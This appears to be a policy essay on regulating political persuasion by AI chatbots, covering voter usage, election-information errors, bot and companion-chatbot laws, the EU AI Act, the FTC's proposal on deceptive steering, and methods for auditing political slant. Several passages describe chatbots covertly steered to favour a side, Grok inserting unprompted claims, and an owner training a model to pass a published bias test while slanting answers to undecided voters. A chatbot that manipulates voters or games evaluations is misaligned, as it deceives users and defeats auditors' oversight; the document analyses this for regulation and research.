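AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. A National Conference on Citizenship survey found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Its question was broader, which may partly explain the higher figure.

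Politics appears to be a minor use of chatbots, based on records of actual conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition of politics and data from April and May. It found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice, and that a state's share of political conversations rose by about a fifth when it held a primary.

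These figures don't contradict the polls. Someone who asks a chatbot about homework and recipes all year and about a ballot once barely affects the share of conversations about elections or voting, but that one conversation could affect their vote. Among American conversations with Claude, that share rose about tenfold from September, to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

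People were much more likely to ask for help choosing when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial election or a ballot measure. Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. But in obscure contests, even an engaged voter may have no opinion yet. The New Republic retells the case of a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and finished in half an hour. He compared it to sitting down over coffee with an expert.

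If the 10% who used AI to choose a candidate all had conversations as persuasive as the one with Lin's pro-Harris chatbot, and all the chatbots favoured the same side, average opinion across the electorate would move by roughly 0.4 points out of 100. That could decide a very close race, but it would require every major company to push in the same direction. Less might be enough in a judicial election, where opinions are weaker and more of the users want a recommendation.

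During the midterms, the better-documented problem with chatbots was factual errors. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

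Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, argued that AI systems that can't get simple facts right should not be providing them.

Other tests found frequent mistakes. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a September study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots prepare guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The chatbots often relied on websites that seemed to be partly written by AI. These mistakes appear to have been unintentional, so a rule against manipulation would not have prevented them.

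### How a chatbot differs from a broadcast

Anyone can record a broadcast, and when a viewer complains about a British programme, Ofcom can watch what the viewer saw. But a chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the company. The best figures on political use of Claude come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them against the conversations.

Outsiders can test a chatbot with their own questions, as the nonprofit did more than 150,000 times, but voters may get different answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections* that MIT researchers are studying how election answers vary between users, and that they think it is too early to say whether the chatbots are biased. Proving that a chatbot leans towards a party takes thousands of answers and some statistics, whereas an investigator needed only one tape to prove that a station broadcast "RATS". The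 company can still object that real users see something else.

Chatbots can also answer objections, as the friends and relatives of Lazarsfeld's Ohio voters could. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The old finding that mass media mostly reinforce existing opinions is therefore a poor guide to chatbots. The ability to answer objections can also help users, who can immediately ask for the other side's case, which radio listeners could not do.

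Like broadcasting, the chatbot industry is concentrated. Hundreds of millions of people use a few companies' models every week, and one change to a model's instructions can affect all of its users. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were crude, and people noticed them quickly. A gentler instruction would have been harder to spot, but the basic income experiment suggests it would also have persuaded fewer people.

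Because a few companies dominate the chatbot market, a regulator has a short list of companies to inspect, much as it did under broadcast licensing when there were three television networks. But the list doesn't cover everyone who can use AI to persuade. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, and a small open-source model trained to persuade can run on a laptop without a licence.

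## Rules written for chatbots since 2018

Legislators began writing rules for chatbots several years before anyone measured how persuasive chatbots were. The earliest rules dealt with automated social media accounts that could do little more than repeat slogans. The newest rules cover steering, which means training or instructing a chatbot so that its answers favour an aim the user did not choose.

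### California's bot law

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's bot law after the 2016 elections, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, to stop deceptive bots in business and politics. The legislature passed it in 2018 and it took effect in July 2019. A bot, under this law, is an online account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use one on people in California under three conditions:

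1. The user of the bot intends to mislead people about its "artificial identity".
2. The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
3. The aim is to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot escapes liability.

The second condition makes the law very narrow. Suppose a campaign runs a thousand fake supporter accounts that all post an accurate summary of its candidate's tax plan. The campaign wants votes and has hidden what the accounts are, but the content is true, so the law may not apply. A court might treat the false impression of popular support as part of the content, though no court seems to have ruled on the point.

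An early version of California's bot law was much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018) describes a bill that covered any undisclosed bot meant to mislead, whatever the subject, and required online platforms to take reports from users and pass on the results to the state's attorney general. Epiq's *California Online Bot Law* recounts that legislators removed the platforms' duties, including a 72-hour deadline for deciding what to do about a reported bot. That left enforcement mostly to the attorney general, who can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. The bot law gives people who were deceived no right to sue. Schwartz (2019) found that the state had budgeted for less than one attorney a year to enforce it.

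There is no publicly known case under the law. Bots are common, so the more likely reasons are that breaches are hard to detect and intent is hard to prove. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) cites researchers who used AI models to run social media accounts that the platforms failed to detect. Most of the 1,000 people in a related study couldn't tell the bots' posts from human ones. An investigator who finds a bot still has to find out who runs it and what they were trying to do.

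In 2025 Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced a bill that would have dropped the 2018 law's intent requirements. A bot that someone could mistake for a human would have had to identify itself at the start of every conversation, whatever the subject, and answer truthfully if asked. The committee gave the example of a customer service bot from Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatologist's office, journalists easily got it to promise that the patient "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". The 2018 law would have given the patient little protection, because nobody was selling anything or asking for a vote.

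The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a rule for all bots, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment. The committee thought this debatable. The bill passed the Assembly and passed one Senate committee unanimously, but the California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *Bots* (2025) that a new civil penalty could lead to more lawsuits and raise court costs. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the bill stopped in committee on 29 August.

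Even the stronger version would have done nothing about steering. People who use ChatGPT or Claude know that they are talking to software. Participants in the eight-week experiment on basic income knew this too, but the researchers hid from them that the software had been instructed to persuade.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing that problem. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain techniques, and an enforcer must establish all four elements of the ban. The European Commission published guidelines that month explaining how it interprets those elements, but they do not bind the courts.

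- **The technique.** The AI system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Flashed words and images count as subliminal, but so can tricks that divert attention from something in plain view. Manipulative techniques work by undermining a person's autonomy, for instance by exploiting a bias or an emotional weakness, while deceptive ones rely on false or misleading information. The Commission accepts that a system may learn such a technique in training without its maker intending it.
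- **Material distortion of behaviour.** This must be either the objective or the effect. A company can therefore break the rule by accident, and good intentions are no defence.
- **An impaired decision.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed choice, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Significant harm.** The decision must cause it or be reasonably likely to. The Commission looks at physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is and how many people it affects.

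Two of the Commission's examples show how much depends on the last element. In the first, a company's well-being chatbot gives advice on exercise. It exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. Some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack. The ban covers this chatbot even if the company did not intend the harm.

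In the second example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It plainly meets the first element, and it may well change what people do. Users may feel unwell while they quit, but the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health is large. The Commission therefore does not count the discomfort as significant harm, and the ban does not apply.

That is a sensible result for smokers, but it makes the rule quite different from older bans on subliminal messages. The FCC's 1974 policy condemned hidden messages whether or not they worked, so a recording was enough to prove a breach. A European regulator with a recording of a manipulative conversation would still need evidence about the user's decision and its consequences.

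The Act's ban fits political persuasion badly because it is aimed mainly at harm to health and money, and a person who votes for a different party after talking to a chatbot has not obviously suffered either. The secret arguments for basic income probably led few people to a different decision, since they barely changed anyone's opinion, so they would probably have failed to meet the third element too. A chatbot that used lies to keep people away from the polls would be a stronger case, but a regulator would have to argue that losing the chance to vote is a significant harm.

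The maximum fine for breaking the manipulation ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose it since August 2025, though several governments were late in choosing one. No decision under the ban appears to be public.

### The duty to disclose AI in Europe

Under Article 50 of the same Act, a company that provides an AI system meant to deal directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it. There is an exception where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The exception probably covers a chatbot app with "AI" in its name, but probably not a voice on a bank's telephone line. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

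Chatbots operating in Europe have had to identify themselves since 2 August 2026. The Commission's proposal in November 2025 to postpone large parts of the Act caused some confusion about start dates, but it mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It didn't change the date for the chatbot notice, but it sought more time for another duty in Article 50, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

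People who use AI to write articles on matters of public interest must also disclose that, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Many political messages will qualify for this exception, since a campaign can have a staff member read them before they go out.

Like the Californian law, Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal whose aims it serves. A notice that the chatbot is not human still helps people who would otherwise mistake it for a friend or a fellow voter, but it is weak protection against a chatbot that everybody already recognises as one.

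### Companion chatbots

Some people treat a chatbot as a friend even after being told what it is. Several states have written laws for "companion" chatbots after reports that teenagers had killed themselves after long, intimate conversations with chatbots. These laws require both disclosure and direct protection.

| State | In force | What users must be told | Other duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
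| New York | November 2025 | All users: that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California | January 2026 | Anyone who might be misled: that the chatbot is AI. Known minors: also a reminder every three hours to take a break | A published procedure on suicide; measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher |
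| Washington | January 2027 | All users: that the chatbot is AI, at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | A procedure on suicide; a ban on manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged | The state's consumer protection law |

The reminders are the easiest part to enforce because checking them takes only a test account and a clock. The limit on commercials in children's programmes is similarly easy to check. It is much less clear that the reminders help, since a lonely person who has been told twice that evening that the companion isn't human may keep talking to it anyway.

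Deciding which chatbots the law covers takes more judgement. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* (2025), California's law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity, research or technical help. But a general-purpose assistant can help someone with a spreadsheet and also console them about a divorce. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that even a business assistant might qualify if people could also use it for companionship.

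Washington's law comes closer to banning techniques. For minors, it forbids methods that prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot, such as excessive praise, prompts to come back for companionship, or expressions of loneliness when the child wants to leave. An investigator can look for these in a transcript without measuring their effect on the child, which makes the rule more practical than Article 5 of the AI Act, although people will still argue about what counts as "excessive" praise. Oregon also passed a companion chatbot law in 2026, which lets injured users sue.

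In January 2026, the month California's law took effect, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analysed a bill to strengthen it. The same month, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, for failing to disclose risks, particularly to children. The Lyon Firm's *Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits* describes this as the first state lawsuit against a chatbot company. The firm recruits clients for such cases, so it has reason to exaggerate their importance, but it usefully points out that Kentucky sued under its ordinary consumer protection act and did not need a chatbot law.

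None of the companion laws restricts what a chatbot may argue about politics. That subject has come up mostly in the federal government, which has approached it through software purchasing, opposition to state laws and consumer protection.

### Two presidential orders

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot gets before a conversation) or similar documents. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay to remove the model.

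The order applies only to what the government buys. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) oppose most of the administration's policy on chatbot speech, but they concede that such a rule may well be lawful, since a government can generally choose which speech it adopts. They object that the order is less neutral than it sounds. The ideas it lists as objectionable, which include "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", all belong to one side of American politics.

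A second order, on 11 December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and called for a bill in Congress to override many of them. It also directed the chairman of the FTC to explain when a state law that requires a company to alter a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The order gave him 90 days to do this, but he took more than six months.

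### The FTC's theory of deceptive steering

The result was the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency published for comment on 1 July. The vote was 2–0 on a commission designed for five members. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, and under the agency's usual test a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* follows the FTC's reasoning closely. It goes like this:

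1. AI companies market their products as tools for solving problems. By doing so they claim, openly or by implication, that the answers are the best that current technology can reasonably produce.
2. People believe this. The FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. A reasonable user therefore expects the model to aim at accuracy, unless the company has told them otherwise.
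4. A company that deliberately steers its model towards some other objective, and keeps quiet about it, is probably deceiving its users.

The company's motive makes no difference, whether it wants to spread its own opinions, avoid public criticism or comply with a state law. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

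Under this theory, ordinary mistakes are not deception. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the FTC separates deliberate steering from "hallucinations", false statements that models produce because of technical limits. So the proposal would not cover the wrong answers chatbots gave about voting during the 2026 midterms.

A law against hidden political aims has a reasonable idea behind it, and it would seem to cover Grok's behaviour in May 2025, when users who asked about baseball got unexpected claims about South Africa. But xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, so the FTC would have had to show that the company itself meant to steer its users.

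The theory also goes well beyond the agency's earlier AI cases, which concerned testable claims. One company, Workado, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said that tests had put the figure at 53%. An official can check such a claim by running the product, but there is no similar test for whether a chatbot's account of affirmative action is the best answer reasonably achievable.

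### How a disclaimer would cure the breach

Since the supposed offence is misleading people about the model's aims, a company can avoid it by being open about them. The FTC says the company must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". It can't bury this in its terms of service. According to Steptoe, boilerplate is unlikely to be enough either, and the notice would have to be prominent and persistent.

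A chatbot might, for example, display a notice above every conversation saying that its maker designed it to favour racial equality over the answer the user asked for. The company could then go on steering the chatbot's answers exactly as before. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) therefore describes the proposal as emphasising disclosure over prohibition.

Few companies would want to print such a notice, and many would think it false. A developer that tests its model for racial bias usually believes that it is making the answers more accurate. It would have to either post the notice and accept the FTC's view of its work, or risk an investigation. The easiest solution may be to stop testing for bias. Earlier disclosure rules were simpler to follow, because a station only has to state who paid.

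A well-made notice might still help, since people seem to resist a chatbot more when they think it is politically biased. The FTC has given companies little guidance on what an adequate notice would contain.

### The conflict with Colorado

The only state law that the FTC singles out is Colorado's 2024 act requiring companies to take care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The legislature replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the replacement had already removed the rules at the centre of the federal objections.

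The FTC also objects to the new version. In its view, the revised act could make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems, and so pushes them to avoid outputs that might have a "disparate impact". A result has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Rozen and Godoy (2026) write in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that a company that trains its chatbot not to discriminate could therefore be breaking federal law.

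The FTC then turns to preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the agency's central claim that a law requiring an AI firm "to deceive its consumers obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

The FTC's own remedy seriously weakens its argument. If a clear notice prevents the deception, a company can obey Colorado's law, post the notice and satisfy the FTC too. Steptoe recommends roughly this approach. Colorado's law would force companies to deceive people only if it also stopped them from explaining what they were doing, and the FTC does not base its case on any such rule. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, objects more broadly that obeying a state's AI law is not deceptive.

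A policy statement can't preempt state law by itself. BCLP notes that such statements are normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. If the FTC sued a company, or a company challenged Colorado's law, a judge would decide whether the state law was preempted and wouldn't have to follow the FTC's view.

### The comments for and against

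In a comment published by TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) supports the FTC's starting point, agreeing that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and that the FTC may act against express claims that turn out to be false. That supports the cases the agency was already bringing, but it gives little support to the new part of its position, in which the company's promise of accuracy is implied and the company breaks it by how it chooses to train the model.

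Several critics think the FTC has misunderstood how companies build chatbots. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a newly trained language model reflects patterns in its training text, whether or not they are true, and is of little use until developers teach it how to answer. Developers do this partly by collecting people's opinions about which answers are better, so every usable chatbot contains human judgements and there is no neutral original for a company to restore. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, makes the same criticism.

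The three groups also distinguish between kinds of AI. "Accuracy" has a clear meaning for software that diagnoses a disease, because doctors can find out whether the patient had it. The term is less clear for software that ranks job applicants, and the groups call it incoherent when applied to a chatbot as a whole. That last claim goes a little too far, because single answers can be right or wrong, and a company that trained its model to give false unemployment figures would make it less accurate by any definition. But the objection is sound for most political questions, where the dispute is about which facts matter.

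Consumer groups dispute the assumption that reducing bias reduces accuracy. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that more than a decade of research on AI systems contradicts it. If a hiring model marks down women because a company used to hire men, it misjudges applicants, and correcting the error makes it more accurate. In other cases, a developer has to give up some predictive accuracy to get more equal results. The FTC treats this trade-off as typical, while the NCLC concentrates on cases where correcting bias improves accuracy.

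The proposal also lacks evidence. Free Press (2026), a media reform group, points out that the FTC must show that a company's conduct was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material. Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the proposal "does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". His article for Techdirt compares the plan with the FTC's defeat over children's advertising, but the evidence was stronger in that case, because in 1978 the staff had research on what young children understood.

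The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, which they consider partisan in origin. They have good grounds, because the statement refers to "so-called 'equity'" and gives no comparable example of a company steering its model to the right. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* observes that the statement reads as if the agency intends to sue over liberal answers. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. They expect officials to pressure companies informally even if no case reaches court.

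Many of the comments also rely on the First Amendment, though they differ on how much chatbot output counts as speech. The ACLU (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the Constitution protects some uses of AI models but not others.

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the responses, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. The law firm Steptoe already advises companies to record their decisions about steering and to check whether obeying a state law would change what users expect from their models.

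## Testing the old rules on a chatbot

A hypothetical US state is about to hold a referendum on a higher income tax for its richest residents. The owner of a widely used chatbot would have to pay the tax, and has trained the chatbot to favour a "no" vote. The chatbot explains the arguments against the tax a little more fully than the arguments for it, but never tells anyone how to vote. When people ask for help with their tax returns, it also recommends a certain brand of software, because the maker pays for each mention. Outsiders don't know about either arrangement.

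### What each rule would catch

A ban on subliminal messages would not cover the slant, because users can read every word of the answers. The European ban on manipulative techniques is broader, but a regulator would struggle to show that explaining one side more fully, as newspaper editorials do every day, impairs anyone's ability to decide. Only the owner's instruction is secret. The evidence for it is in training records and staff messages, so the most likely witness is an employee. A technique ban would be more useful if the chatbot invented statistics or gave "yes" voters the wrong polling date, since an investigator could find those in a transcript.

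The equal time rule protects rival candidates, and a referendum has none. Legislators could recognise an official campaign for each side, as Britain does, but it is harder to decide what those campaigns should receive. A chatbot has no broadcast schedule to divide between them, and this one favours the "no" side in individual sentences of its answers to voters' questions. The closest equivalent would be a short statement from each campaign under every answer about the referendum. Anyone with an account could check that the statements appeared, but the answers themselves would be just as slanted.

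The 1967 cigarette ruling required messages for only one side, which was easier to justify because officials already agreed that smoking was dangerous. There is no such agreement about a tax, so a regulator would have to prove that the chatbot was slanted before ordering a reply from the "yes" side. The owner could also avoid the duty by making the chatbot refuse all questions about the referendum.

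A limit on the government's own persuasion matters only if officials are behind the slant. If a federal agency paid the owner to oppose the tax, auditors could look for the payment. A hint that a friendly company will win a contract leaves much less evidence, and the chatbot's answers would look the same either way. Brookings warns in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* of pressure on companies to make their chatbots more conservative to please the administration. Its researchers tested seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

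Sponsor disclosure fits the software company's paid mention very well, because there is a contract, a payment and an obvious place for the words "paid recommendation". The FTC could enforce the rule, as it already does for hidden endorsements elsewhere online. The rule would miss the political slant completely, because an owner who steers a chatbot for personal benefit has no sponsor to disclose.

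### Advertising inside the answer

OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. They appear at the bottom of the response with a clear label, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Develops Stress-Test to Reduce Political Bias in ChatGPT Responses*. This separates them from the answer, as a commercial break separates advertisements from a television program.

A paid mention inside the answer is much harder to spot. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot without advertising, one that worked products into its answers without saying so, or one that did the same with a label. People had trouble noticing the unlabelled advertisements and rated those answers higher. Once they knew about the advertising, they found it manipulative and less trustworthy. A company therefore has a commercial reason to leave the label off, just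 as record companies preferred to pay disc jockeys in secret.

Outsiders could ask the imagined chatbot about tax software a thousand times and count the recommendations, but a brand may appear often because it gets good reviews. Only a contract or a payment record would prove that the software company had paid to be recommended. Researchers also often test a model through an API, which lets programmers send it questions without using the app, and the results can differ from what app users see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's product recommendations relied mostly on editorial and review sites in the app, but more on manufacturers and brands through the API.

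### Measuring a slant

A balance duty is the only old rule aimed directly at one-sided content. Nobody can read everything a chatbot writes, so a regulator would have to measure the slant of a sample.

Anthropic tests chatbots for political even-handedness with paired prompts, which ask for the same work from opposite sides, such as one essay for a tax and another against it. A grader judges whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

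The grader was itself a Claude model. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The choice of grader can still matter. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had three AI models judge the same pairs of texts, and the share judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's test.

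OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. OpenAI used one of its own models to check the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without a good reason. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

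OpenAI also applied this method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of bias. But very few conversations are about politics. If one answer in 20,000 concerned the tax referendum, the imagined chatbot could slant every such answer and its owner could still report a figure below 0.01%.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judge their slant. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, OpenAI's most and Google's least. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*,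 the three researchers caution that such perceptions are only one criterion among several.

Four newer tests asked other kinds of question:

- The Washington Post reused Westwood's questions but allowed only 30 words per answer. A reporter recorded which side's arguments each answer contained, as Schaul (2026) explains in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*
- The design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and not to hedge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).
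- Swedish researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues and compared the 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the results.
- For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts.

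OpenAI's models came out very differently depending on the test:

| Source | What the test asked for | Result for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The same work for each side | 89% for even-handedness |
| Schaul | A 30-word answer to a political question | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |
| Bot Mutiny | The name of one candidate | The Democrat in 97% of answers |
| Chalmers University of Technology | Ordinary writing tasks on Swedish issues | Mostly neutral texts |
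| Algorithms+Elections Project | Voting advice in users' own accounts | An outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers |

The tests covered different versions of the model, but differences in the questions probably explain more of the variation in results. A chatbot may almost never recommend a candidate in ordinary use and still pick Democrats when told not to hedge. Grok, also told not to hedge, picked Republicans in 92% of its answers.

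The imagined chatbot could easily pass a paired-prompt test. It would write equally good essays for both sides on request, and its slant would show only when someone asked what the tax would do. Anthropic has published its test for others to use, so a dishonest owner could train a chatbot to pass it.

### What counts as neutral

The Washington Post's test shows how awkward neutrality can be. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers, including one about whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and politics at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about". Many scholars go further and argue that a middle position is itself political and tends to help the stronger side. *The Political Ideology of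 Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that nobody can define political bias well because political neutrality has no good definition.

This goes too far for practical purposes, because people can agree that an answer is lopsided without agreeing on the exact centre. Hall told the Post that most political questions require people to combine the facts with their own values. A regulator could apply one standard to the facts and another to the values. If the best estimates are that the tax would raise two billion dollars a year, the chatbot should give that figure, even if it helps the "yes" side. Whether the rich ought to pay more is a question of values, so the chatbot should explain both sides with equal care. Officials would still have to decide which estimates are the best.

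Whether the owner's secret training would breach a balance duty also depends on how the chatbot leaned beforehand. In the Post's test, OpenAI's model endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy. If the imagined chatbot originally leaned the same way, the training might bring it close to an even split, and the owner could claim to have corrected a bias. The owner would then have steered the chatbot without breaching the duty, while a rival company whose chatbot leaned towards "yes" would be in breach even if nobody intended it to lean that way.

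### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose auditors ask the chatbot about the tax in many different ways and record whether each answer favours "yes" or "no". A fair chatbot should favour each side about half the time. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 lean, and they accept a 5% risk of accusing a fair chatbot. The number of prompts they need is:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780

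The 0.05 is the distance between 55% and an even split. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The other two numbers are the standard deviations of a single answer, first for a fair chatbot and then for a slanted one. With 780 answers, the auditors would report a slant if either side won at least 418.

| True lean | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | About 190 |
| 55 to 45 | About 780 |
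| 52 to 48 | About 4,900 |
| 51 to 49 | About 19,600 |

A balanced answer doesn't help the auditors find which way the chatbot leans. If four in five answers are balanced, the auditors need about 3,900 prompts to collect 780 answers that favour one side or the other.

The prompts must also be independent. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation in their measure came from differences between prompts that shared a topic, language and model. Asking one question 780 times would therefore mostly show how the chatbot responds to that wording. If auditors used 78 wordings ten times each, and answers to the same wording had a correlation of 0.5, the 780 answers would give only about as much information as 140 independent ones.

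Finding out whether the owner changed the chatbot takes more work. Auditors could compare it with an earlier version, but they would need about 1,560 prompts per version to detect a five-point difference, and the company may have withdrawn the earlier one.

Even so, an audit is much better evidence than a complaint. Regular listeners struggled to prove that a station was unbalanced, and a chatbot user has seen only a few conversations. One answer favouring "no" is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot that leans 55 to 45 towards "no" is only slightly more likely to give that answer than a fair one. Complaints can still alert a regulator to a possible problem, and they are enough when the slant is as crude as Grok's remarks about South Africa.

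### What private conversations hide

An auditor with a new account may not see what voters see. The Algorithms+Elections Project put each question to each participant's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the political slant of the answers without being told which had used memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is tiny and the results are preliminary, but averaging answers across users would largely hide such shifts, because those towards opposite parties cancel out. The owner in the referendum case could hide much more by steering only undecided users who live in the state.

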